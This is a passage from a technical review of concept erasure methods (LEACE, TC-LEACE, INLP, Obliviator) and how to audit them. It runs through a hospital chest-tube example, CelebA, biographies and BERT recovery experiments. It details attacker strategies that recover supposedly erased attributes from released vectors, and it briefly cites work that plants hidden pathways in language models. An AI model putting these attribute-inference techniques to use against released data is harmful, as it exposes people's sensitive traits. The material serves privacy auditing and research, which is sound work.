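Obliviator tries to preserve information by keeping the codes' HSIC with the original vectors high. Simai and colleagues point out that this can favour the wrong codes. Multiplying a code by a constant loses no information but can change its HSIC.

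The guarantees assume that each vector is a function of Z and another factor independent of Z, and that different combinations of the two produce different vectors. The proofs about information also assume discrete data, although the experiments use continuous vectors. Independence is unlikely to hold in the biographies, where gender and profession are related. A simulation gradually increased the dependence between the concept and one of three other features. A network trained to predict the concept from the codes stayed near chance throughout, but as the dependence grew, the codes lost more of that feature while keeping the other two almost intact.

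On BERT's biography vectors, the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 54.7%, one point above the 53.7% from always guessing the majority gender, and profession accuracy fell from about 80% to 72.3%. Simai and colleagues tested Obliviator the same way. With gender accuracy near 56%, their autoencoder kept about 74% profession accuracy, compared with 61% for Obliviator with profession labels and 56% without them. On LLaMA's vectors, the autoencoder kept 81% profession accuracy, but the attacker still predicted gender correctly about 63% of the time.

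The team trained each version five times and reported the run with the best balance between task accuracy and leakage. The best run shows what the method can achieve, but a hospital will deploy the result of one particular run and needs to test that result.

### The attacker's family still matters

An eraser designed for independence might still leave a dependence that some families of classifiers exploit better than others. Simai and colleagues tested their codes against three additional kinds of attacker: a network with four hidden layers, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and nearest neighbours. They trained the network from three random starting points and tried seven settings for the SVM and two for nearest neighbours.

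| Dataset | Majority guess | Network | SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (gender) | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| DIAL-MENTION (race) | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT (race) | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

On DIAL-MENTION, the network beat the majority guess by less than 3 points, while nearest neighbours, the simplest of the three attackers, beat the majority guess by more than 7. An audit that used only the network would have reported less than half of the leakage that nearest neighbours found. On DIAL-SENTIMENT, nearest neighbours did worst of the three.

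Simai and colleagues conclude that their main results do not depend on using a network as the attacker. That conclusion is reasonable for ranking erasers, and all the scores are low compared with those on the original vectors. For a privacy audit, the relevant figure is the 57.3%, and another family of classifiers might raise it further.

Akbari and colleagues ran similar checks on Obliviator. Random forests and a network with five hidden layers did not recover more gender information than their usual attackers. They also measured how well the network fit its own training data. If the two groups' vectors were clearly separate, a flexible network should be able to learn to tell them apart, even if the rule it learned did not carry over to new people. As erasure progressed, training accuracy also fell almost to chance. They caution that a sufficiently flexible classifier can memorise any finite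 set of distinct points, so this check is useful only with a network of moderate flexibility.

### Why finite tests cannot establish independence

An auditor can also test for independence without choosing a classifier. Simai and colleagues calculated the HSIC between codes and concept labels on held-out tweets. They then shuffled the labels 500 times and recalculated it each time, which shows what values to expect if the codes and labels are unrelated. The test rejects independence if the original value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size.

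| Vectors | Samples of 1,000 | Samples of 2,000 | Samples of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either dataset | 20 of 20 rejected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, DIAL-MENTION | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, DIAL-SENTIMENT | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the codes were independent of the concept, the test would reject independence in about one sample in 20, whatever the sample size. Rejections instead become more frequent as the sample grows, which is strong evidence that some dependence remains, so the guarantee against all classifiers does not apply to these codes. An auditor with only 1,000 tweets would have found no sign of this dependence.

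The erasure still reduced the held-out HSIC substantially, by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-MENTION and 67 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. A dependence that takes thousands of examples to detect may also take many labels to exploit, so a hospital might reasonably worry less about a site with fifty labelled patients than about one with five thousand.

Training adds another gap between the theory and the result. Comparing every pair of vectors takes a lot of computation, so both Obliviator and the autoencoder approximate the Gaussian kernel with a finite number of random features, between 1,500 and 6,000 for Obliviator and 16,384 for the autoencoder. If the HSIC is zero for a fixed, finite list of features, the groups have equal averages on those features, as they did on the second-degree features of the eight points, but their distributions can still differ. Simai and colleagues address this by using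 the exact kernel in their held-out test, and they found little difference when they also trained with it.

No sample size rules out a leak that affects very few people. Suppose half the population has Z = 1, and an eraser hides Z perfectly for 99.9% of people but leaves it fully readable for the rest. The best attacker's accuracy is then 50.05%, so an auditor would need about four million test cases for the excess over chance to reach two standard errors.

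The attacker could still be certain about the exposed people, and the EDPB counts that kind of success as a breach of anonymity. An auditor can look for it by scoring each attacker's most confident predictions separately. In a test set of 10,000, about ten people would be exposed. If an attacker singled them out and was right about all ten, its overall accuracy would still look like chance, but guessing would get all ten right only about one time in a thousand.

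## Testing an attacker who already knows the task label

In the hospital's chest X-rays, 39% of the images with a pneumothorax also show a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others. A partner site that knows a patient's diagnosis can therefore make an informed guess about the tube without using the erased vector. He and colleagues call this imputation. They use the term conditional leakage for any extra information in the vector that helps the site work out which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

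No eraser can prevent someone who already has the diagnosis from using it to guess the erased concept. The audit has to separately measure conditional leakage, which is the information the vector adds about the concept once the diagnosis is known.

### What the label alone reveals

Let π₁ be the share of people with Z = 1 whose task label is 1, let π₀ be the same share among people with Z = 0, and let β = π₁ − π₀. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77.

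Suppose an attacker ranks people by their task label alone. Given one random person with Z = 1 and one with Z = 0, the label ranks them correctly with probability π₁(1 − π₀), ranks them the wrong way round with probability (1 − π₁)π₀, and otherwise ties. With ties counting half,

AUROC = ½ + ½[π₁(1 − π₀) − (1 − π₁)π₀] = ½ + β/2

If β is negative, the attacker reverses the ranking, so the best AUROC from the label alone is ½ + |β|/2. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. For the X-rays, it is 0.886.

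A high ceiling does not mean that the attacker can be sure about any one patient. A site that guessed "tube" for every pneumothorax image would be wrong 61% of the time, so a vector that identified the 39% with tubes would still reveal a lot.

He and colleagues prove that if the vector is independent of Z among people with the same label, even an attacker with both the vector and the label cannot exceed the ceiling. An AUROC above the ceiling is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, but one below it does not rule leakage out, because the attack may have separated people who share a label while ranking people with different labels poorly.

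In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to send face images over a noisy channel, with smiling as the task and gender as the concept to erase. An attacker with the erased vectors predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, while the best guess from the true task label was right 58.0% of the time. From this comparison, they concluded that the vectors reveal no more about gender than the task prediction does.

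Two of their other results weaken that conclusion. An attacker who saw only the system's task prediction reached 57.4%. Anyone with the vector can compute such a prediction, so an attacker with the vector can do better than 54.8%. A version of the system with no privacy protection scored 56.9%, also below 58.0%, so it would have passed the same test.

### Comparing people who share a label

The conditional AUROC is the probability that an attacker's score ranks a random person with Z = 1 above a random person with Z = 0 when both have the same task label. The auditor calculates an AUROC within each label and averages the results, weighting each by its number of pairs (the number of people with Z = 1 times the number with Z = 0).

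1. Count the people with each combination of W and Z, and calculate the imputation ceiling.
2. Freeze the eraser and train attackers who receive both the erased vector and the true task label. Use several families of classifier, as for any nonlinear attacker.
3. Score the attackers on new people, comparing only those who share a label.
4. Report the AUROC for each label as well as the average, with the number of people behind each figure.

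The variation on the four clusters shows how much this test can add. In it, the data holder releases only the second coordinate, and W is 1 when the first coordinate is positive and 0 when it is negative.

| W | Released number | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

Half the people in each concept group have W = 1, so β is zero and the imputation ceiling is 0.5. An attacker who sees only the released number cannot beat 0.5 either. But the conditional AUROC is 1, because W and the released number together determine Z.

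An auditor can still miss this leak by using a logistic regression with W and the released number as its two inputs. The regression learns nothing because it has to give the released number the same weight for both labels. Ranking people by the released number gives an AUROC of 1 among those with W = 1 and 0 among those with W = 0, which average to 0.5. The auditor can detect the leak by fitting a separate probe for each label or by using a network that can model the interaction between the two inputs.

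### Why linear erasure cannot succeed both overall and within labels

He et al. show that when the task and the concept are associated, an eraser can pass the linear test both on the whole population and within each label only if the vectors it produces contain no linear information about the task.

Let q be the share of people with W = 1. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares with Z = 1 among people with W = 1 and W = 0, μ₁ and μ₀ the mean vectors of those two groups, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between the vector and Z within them. By the law of total covariance, the overall covariance is the average covariance within the labels plus the covariance between the labels' averages:

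Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Linear guardedness on the whole population makes the left side zero, and linear guardedness within each label makes c₀ and c₁ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. When the task and the concept are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ, so μ₁ and μ₀ must be equal. The theorem about equal means then implies that no linear predictor of W can have a lower loss than a constant guess.

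A stronger eraser does not resolve the conflict. He et al. also prove that if the vector is fully independent of Z but still carries any information about a task label associated with Z, it must depend on Z among people who share that label. The linear version of this result applies to SPLINCE, which preserves the vector's covariance with the task label by design.

In an example population of 100 people, each person's vector consists of two numbers, the values of W and Z. LEACE replaces the first number with W − 0.6(Z − 0.5) and the second with the constant 0.5.

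| People | W | Z | First number after LEACE | First number after TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

After LEACE, the first number averages 0.5 in both concept groups, so a fitted linear probe for Z returns a constant. But among people with W = 1, the first number is 0.7 for everyone with Z = 1 and 1.3 for everyone else, so anyone who knows W can determine Z.

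The erasure also makes W harder to predict. Before erasure, the first number differed by 1 between people with W = 1 and people with W = 0. Between the two largest groups, which contain 80 of the 100 people, the difference is now 0.4, or 1 − β. A recipient could still tell the two groups apart in this noiseless example, but real vectors are noisy, so the groups would overlap.

He and colleagues use this to forecast how erasure will affect task performance, so the hospital can estimate the loss before it erases anything. Suppose a linear task score is normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups and has an AUROC of 0.90 within each concept group. With β = 0.77, LEACE would lower the AUROC to about 0.62 for pairs that follow the association, such as a pneumothorax with a tube and a healthy lung without one. It would raise the AUROC to about 0.99 for pairs that go against the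 association, but those are much rarer.

### Erasing only what the label does not explain

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), an alternative from He and colleagues, uses the same formula as LEACE but targets the covariance with Z within each label instead of the overall covariance. It removes at most two directions, those of c₀ and c₁, so the groups with Z = 1 and Z = 0 have equal means within each label. Among erasers that achieve this with a matrix multiplication and a shift, it moves the vectors least.

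In the example with 100 people, TC-LEACE leaves the first number equal to W and changes the second to 0.8 for people with W = 1 and 0.2 for the others. These are the shares of people with Z = 1 under each label, so the vector now contains no information beyond W and what W implies about Z.

The hospital needs both diagnoses and tube labels to fit TC-LEACE but needs neither to apply it, because every patient's vector goes through the same map. Eid and colleagues instead fit a separate LEACE projector for each task label and choose between them with a predicted label. If that prediction is wrong, the system applies a projector fitted to a different group.

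TC-LEACE does not ensure linear guardedness on the whole population. In the example, a linear probe for Z would score 0.8 after TC-LEACE, equal to the imputation ceiling, so an auditor who tested only the vectors would report a failure. TC-LEACE is also not designed to remove nonlinear information about Z within a label.

### Chest tubes in 19,237 X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Experts had marked a pneumothorax in 3,196 images and a chest tube in 1,423, and 1,253 showed both. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. He and colleagues used separate groups of patients to fit the erasers, train the attackers and test them. Each attack used a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

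| AUROC | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker sees only the vector | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Two common audits would have passed the LEACE vectors. A linear probe fitted to the data used for the erasure scored exactly 0.5, as it must. The ordinary attack on new patients scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But the conditional attack scored 0.771. When He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels among patients with the same diagnosis, the score rarely exceeded 0.578 by chance.

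The ordinary attack misses this because about 80% of the pairs it ranks have different diagnoses. LEACE makes those pairs harder to rank, which lowers the overall score even if the vectors still separate patients who share a diagnosis.

Using the ordinary attack also makes the ranking of the erasers misleading. It scores 0.857 on TC-LEACE's vectors and 0.804 on LEACE's, but the conditional attack scores almost the same on both. The 0.053 difference is consistent with TC-LEACE having kept what the diagnosis implies about tubes.

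LEACE mainly harms recipients who train linear classifiers. It lowered the linear pneumothorax classifier's AUROC by 0.176, and 73% of that loss came from pairs of images that differed in tube status. TC-LEACE reduced the loss to 0.042. For a neural network, the losses were only 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE, so recipients who train one have little reason to care which eraser the hospital uses. The network's small loss under LEACE also means that LEACE mostly hid the diagnostic information from linear classifiers instead of removing it.

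LEACE made the linear classifier worse at detecting a pneumothorax, especially in patients with a tube. Against images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, its AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.614 for a pneumothorax with a tube, and from 0.886 to 0.808 for one without. Part of the loss on patients with a tube might be acceptable, because a tube usually means that someone has already treated the patient, so a classifier that relies on tubes is of limited clinical use. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on patients without a tube, with an AUROC of 0.854.

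TC-LEACE's guarantee did not fully hold for new patients, where a logistic attacker scored 0.624, slightly more than after LEACE. To separate sampling error from the conflict between the two goals, He and colleagues refitted the erasers on the same vectors the hospital would release. The logistic attacker then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The covariance formula therefore predicts some of the leakage after LEACE. A neural network still scored 0.655 after the refitted TC-LEACE, so neither eraser protects against the partner site in the hospital's threat model.

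One existing defence made the conditional leak worse. It calculates the average difference between the vectors of patients with and without a tube, then removes that difference using each patient's known tube status. The neural attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO's vectors, and from 0.803 to 0.946 on those of another medical encoder, BiomedCLIP. The example of the 100 people shows how this can happen. If the vector contained only W, the two concept groups would differ by 0.6 on average. Subtracting 0.6 from the vector of everyone with Z = 1 makes the averages equal, but it adds information about Z to a vector that had contained only W.

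Each X-ray test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, yet these account for just over half of the pairs in the conditional AUROC. The attackers' validation data had between one and nine such images, too few to choose an attacker by its conditional score, so He and colleagues used the ordinary score. For BiomedCLIP, this sometimes selected the weaker attacker. The reported conditional AUROC was 0.648, although the neural network alone reached 0.731. The team had also explored these X-rays before fixing its hypotheses, and the study covers only one medical concept.

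### Faces and biographies

He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, to test how the results depend on β. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, one as the task and the other as the concept, with vectors from four general-purpose image encoders. |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684.

Three attacks on the same LEACE vectors gave very different average AUROCs:

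| Attacker who sees only the vector | AUROC, range across encoders |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The linear probe's slightly higher scores on new people reflect how well the erasure generalises. The neural network's scores come from information LEACE was not designed to remove.

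The AUROC conditional on the task label was between 0.860 and 0.900, on average only about 0.003 lower than the ordinary AUROC. The difference grew with |β|, reaching 0.008 to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. When the task and concept are weakly associated, an auditor who can make only one change would therefore learn more from replacing a linear probe with a nonlinear one than from adding the task label.

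The advantage of TC-LEACE also depended on how strongly the task and concept were associated. In the most strongly associated third of task-concept pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on pairs of people who differ in the concept. In the least associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. The average loss over all 85 task-concept pairs fell, but not statistically significantly after correction for the number of tests. Most CelebA attributes, such as high cheekbones, are not sensitive, so these results show how the method behaves but provide little evidence about real privacy harms.

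*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* provides independent evidence from biographies of surgeons and nurses, where guessing gender from profession, or the reverse, would be right 88% of the time. Versions of several erasers were selected for which a linear gender probe on the whole population had a balanced accuracy below 55% on training and validation data. Separate linear gender probes were then fitted for surgeons and nurses. Converted from the paper's leakage scale, their balanced accuracy was 99.3% on the original vectors, 97.5% after LEACE, and 93.2% after Obliviator, which aims for full independence.

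KRaM, another nonlinear eraser, had the lowest result, 79.4%, but it also lowered the accuracy of a linear profession classifier from 97% to 68%.

These leaks are much larger than the 0.606 that a logistic regression reached on the X-rays, although the two measures differ. Vectors from biographies may contain more linear information about gender. The attackers also differed in that He and colleagues' logistic regression had to use the same weights for both diagnoses. A separate probe for each diagnosis might have found more in the X-rays.

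### Whether imputation is a harm

The conditional test allows anything the task label implies. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a release, rests on a similar idea. Experts in that field stated this idea in the title of a 2021 response to research on the US census, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, describe an attacker who guesses that every construction worker in a dataset is male. The guess may be right 98% of the time, but only because 98% of construction workers are men. An auditor who compared this with a 50% baseline would report a serious leak and might block a useful release. They recommend setting the baseline by predicting each person's attribute from the original data about everyone else, with the best method available,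 and counting only an attacker's improvement over that baseline.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that many published attacks fail this kind of comparison. The attacks try to infer a sensitive attribute of people in a model's training data. In most tests, an attacker with similar data but no access to the model did about as well as the published attack. Always guessing the most common value sometimes did even better.

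They do not conclude that imputation is harmless. In one experiment, an attacker tried to pick out 100 Hispanic patients from Texas hospital records, where about 28% of patients were Hispanic. The figures are the share of the attacker's 100 picks that were correct.

| Records the attacker already has | Without the model | With the model's internal values |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
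| 50 | 24% | 50% |

The model added little for an attacker who already knew the population well. An attacker with only 50 records did no better than chance without the model, but twice as well with it. Jayaraman and Evans count this as a privacy risk even when the model reveals only general patterns, because the attacker can use those patterns to guess better about a particular person.

*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) makes a related distinction between ideal imputation, by someone who knows the correlations in the training data, and practical imputation, by someone whose data come from a somewhat different population. The imputation ceiling is an ideal baseline in this sense. An attack that beats only practical imputation still shows that the model has leaked something, so the hospital should also consider what a partner site could guess before the release. Any clinician knows that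 tubes are common after a pneumothorax, but might be less familiar with the association between another diagnosis and treatment.

Stadler and colleagues raise a different objection, about consent. In a dataset of face images, they found that the label "attractive" correlates with gender. Someone who agreed to let a service rate their attractiveness might not expect it to learn their gender. The attacker's accuracy rose only slightly in this case, but a vector could pass a conditional test perfectly and still let the attacker infer gender.

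Stadler and colleagues' proof that a useful release cannot hide everything also limits what a pass for one concept can mean. In security, the least-privilege principle is to give each user only the access their job requires. Stadler and colleagues apply it to vectors by measuring the factor by which adding the vector to the task label improves an attacker's chance of guessing an attribute correctly. They take the largest factor over all attributes. If every task label is possible for every input, this factor is at least as large as the vector's improvement on the task. Suppose a vector raises the accuracy of predicting the diagnosis from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5. For some other attribute, it must then raise an attacker's accuracy by a factor of about 1.5 or more over guessing from the diagnosis alone.

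In the experiments, hiding the attribute that leaked most from a representation always left another attribute whose leak was larger than the representation's gain on its task. TC-LEACE does not contradict the theorem, because it targets a single named concept. A hospital that hides which patients with the same diagnosis have chest tubes may still reveal their age or sex, and would need to test for each separately.

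If the hospital finds an imputation ceiling of 0.886 unacceptable, a better eraser will not help as long as recipients get the diagnoses. The hospital would have to withhold both the diagnoses and any vectors that predict them well, or restrict who may use the release.

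## Testing whether the network's later layers recover the concept

When a developer erases a concept partway through a network, the remaining layers receive the edited vectors. These layers are nonlinear, so they can compute things that a linear probe cannot. But their weights are fixed, and nobody trained them to extract the concept from edited vectors. A linear probe at the edited layer can therefore understate the risk that the later layers recover the concept, while a strong probe trained there can overstate it.

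Suppose the edited layer outputs the four clusters, and the next layer has two units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1). ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Point | Z | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A logistic probe at the edited layer predicts Z no better than chance, but one layer later a linear probe can recover Z perfectly from the sum of the two units.

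Suppose instead that the next layer's units are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), and the network passes nothing else forward. Because x₁ is independent of Z, no later layer can recover Z. A small network trained on the erased vectors would still predict Z every time, but its accuracy would not show whether the original network's output depends on Z.

### Running the test

1. Fit the eraser at one layer, apply it there, and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged.
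2. At each later layer, train a linear probe for Z on the edited run and another on the unedited run, and score both on new people. If the scores are close, the network has recovered the concept by that layer.
3. Measure how the network's output changes, both in accuracy and in the probabilities it assigns.
4. Repeat the first three steps with random subspaces in place of the concept.
5. Erase at every layer and measure the output again.

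In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector, and the layers move information between tokens. If the auditor edits only some tokens, later layers can copy the concept back from the others. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) addresses this problem in language models that answer questions in the role of a described person. It erases a subspace at every token from the question to the answer, and at every layer in a band, so that within that band the model cannot restore the information from the description. Its control uses 20 random subspaces of the same rank, and it sets pass marks based on both the typical random effect and the largest ones.

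### Recovery in BERT and in an astronomy model

In the standard experiment on recovery, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) used INLP to erase linguistic properties from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained linear probes on all the later layers. They ran BERT both with the word in question visible and with it masked, so that BERT had to infer it from context.

When the input words were visible, BERT largely recovered part-of-speech information after an early erasure. When the team erased this information at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below their usual accuracy. Erasing it in the later part of the network lowered accuracy by 16.6 to 46.4 points.

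With masked words, by contrast, later layers recovered little part-of-speech information. After an erasure at the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag and 84.4% for a probe on the unedited final layer. The difference plausibly arises because a visible word usually reveals its own part of speech, which lets later layers recompute it, but Elazar and colleagues leave the explanation open. They also left BERT's special tokens, which mark the boundaries of a text, unedited, so some of the recovered information may have come from those tokens.

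*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) reports recovery in AION-1, a model that can estimate a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from brightness measurements and images. After the researchers erased the galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first of 12 blocks, a probe could read it again one layer later.

The same study shows why removing one component may have little effect. In the first block, a linear probe on the output of one attention head (a unit that combines information from different tokens) explained 77% of the variation in spatial extent, compared with 64% for the next best head. Yet disabling that head barely affected the redshift predictions, because other heads carried the same information.

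Other recent repetitions still use BERT. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies LEACE at each of BERT's 12 layers, with random erasures of matched size as a control. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a test of sentence pairs from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at some other layers improved accuracy. These results give little indication of how readily today's large language models recover an erased concept.

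### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing, introduced in *LEACE*, erases the concept at every layer. It is meant to stop later layers from using the concept if they recover it. The order of fitting matters because an edit at one layer changes the vectors that all later layers receive.

Suppose we add a third coordinate equal to Z to the four clusters, and the next layer outputs the sum of the two ReLU units minus that coordinate. In the unedited network, the output is Z − Z = 0 for every example, so an eraser fitted to that output has nothing to remove. Applying LEACE at the first layer replaces the third coordinate with its average, 0.5. The output becomes Z − 0.5, which reveals Z completely, and the eraser fitted on the unedited network does not remove it.

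Belrose and colleagues fit the erasers in sequence. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer's vectors from the result, and fit the next eraser on those. Storing the intermediate vectors took up to 500 gigabytes in their experiments. Recomputing them avoids the storage, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

Each erasure in scrubbing prevents the next layer from recovering the concept linearly, but it does not remove nonlinear information. In the original example, the two ReLU units output (1, 0) and (0, 1) for Z = 1, and (0, 0) for Z = 0. LEACE moves these points to (0.75, −0.25), (−0.25, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25). The group means are now equal, but the difference between the coordinates is still 1 or −1 for Z = 1 and 0 for Z = 0, so another pair of ReLU units could recover Z.

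In the 2023 part-of-speech experiment described earlier, scrubbing made language models much worse at predicting text. These are the errors for the other four models, again in bits per byte, although the paper labels them as perplexity:

| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE at every layer | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
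| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. However, the last column shows that after scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models, including Pythia 6.9B, predicted text less well than a simple count of how often each token occurs. Losing parts of speech should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the error probably arose because the remaining layers received vectors unlike any they had processed in training.

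### When the change in behaviour is damage

The main objection to these tests is that a network may behave differently because the edit damaged it, not because the concept is missing. An edit can do damage by removing too much. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the main *Amnesic Probing* experiment in 2025 with more precise erasers. Both teams erased from BERT's last layer, where only the word-prediction step remains, and measured how often BERT still predicted a visible word correctly. Its accuracy without erasure was 94.1%. Each cell gives the accuracy after erasing the concept, then after erasing the same number of random directions.

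| Eraser | Grammatical roles | Detailed parts of speech | Basic parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 2020 | 7.1% / 12.3% | 12.3% / 56.5% | 61.9% / 89.7% |
| INLP, 2025 | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| LEACE, 2025 | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the 2025 run, INLP did less damage than random erasure for two of the three properties, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses them. INLP removed several hundred directions in both cases. LEACE removed at most 45 and did more damage than random erasure every time. The estimated importance of the properties also depended on the erasure method. INLP made BERT seem unable to predict words without information about grammatical roles, but when LEACE erased that information, BERT lost only about 7 points.

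A random control does not show whether the eraser also removed other properties that correlate with the concept. As a second check, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrained the part after the edit. If accuracy returns to normal, the missing labels can account for the loss. In the 2025 run, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% after LEACE, but to only 87.1% after INLP had removed grammatical roles. Adding labels and retraining improves even an unedited BERT by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would be about 97% to 98%, not BERT's normal accuracy.

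Even a small edit can produce vectors that never occur naturally. If an eraser sets x₂ to zero on the four clusters, every vector moves to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), where there were none before. A later unit that responds only when x₂ is near zero would then switch from inactive to active on every input.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with three common ways of editing a network's vectors. They call a shift harmless if the rest of the network responds as it would have without the shift, and "pernicious" if the shift activates pathways that are normally unused. The same shift can be harmless for a claim about the network's output but misleading for a claim about how the network produces that output.

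Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. On a gender task, they used a method that searches for edits with a chosen effect on the output. In 81% to 100% of its successes, the method worked mainly through the planted pathways. That figure does not apply to LEACE, which does not search for edits that change the output. However, the result shows that an expected change in the output is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it.

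A more specific prediction can help distinguish general damage to the model from its use of the concept. Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness. Across all galaxies, this lowered R², the share of variation in redshift that the model explained, from 0.931 to 0.556. General damage should affect all galaxies about equally, but R² was 0.671 for the most compact fifth and 0.309 for the most extended fifth. With an extended blob, the trend reversed. The errors were largest where the blob's extent differed most from the galaxy's, which is good evidence that the model uses extent.

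### Probes that pick up the wrong feature

An eraser can also damage a network that never used the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely on task features even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. An eraser built from that probe then removes task information.

In an example with four people, each person has a profession feature and a gender feature. A fixed head accepts people whose profession feature is positive. Its decisions are always correct and don't use the gender feature.

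| Qualified | Z | Profession feature | Gender feature | Profession feature after one INLP step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No | 1 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| No | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | −3 | 2 |

The gender feature alone separates the two values of Z. But INLP uses a linear SVM, which maximizes the gap between the two groups, and adding the two features together gives a wider gap. The sum is 2 for everyone with Z = 1 and −2 for everyone with Z = 0. INLP therefore removes the direction (1, 1), which mixes profession and gender. The head now accepts the qualified person with Z = 0 and rejects the one with Z = 1, so it has become biased. Its accuracy also falls to 75%, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that the head had relied on gender. Z is still partly readable, so INLP takes another step, which removes the only remaining direction and makes the head reject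 everyone.

LEACE would leave this head's decisions unchanged, because the average profession feature is the same for both values of Z. LEACE can fail in a similar way when the task and the concept are correlated. In the earlier example of 100 people, a head that accepts everyone whose first number exceeds 0.9 would accept all 50 people with W = 1 before LEACE. After LEACE, it would accept only the 10 of them with Z = 0.

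Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in fine-tuned language models. They trained classifiers only on examples with a single concept value, so that the classifiers would not use the concept, and then applied INLP. When the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation as the concept, accuracy fell to random guessing whenever the task and the concept were correlated. Stopping INLP early was not safe either, because in a synthetic task the partly edited classifiers relied more on the concept than the originals did.

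They recommend running any eraser on a classifier known not to use the concept, and checking that it does not start to. They also propose a spuriousness score for cases in which nobody knows what the classifier uses:

score = |1 − A / A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on people who go against the usual association between task and concept, and A* is the accuracy that a classifier trained without that association achieves on the same people. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

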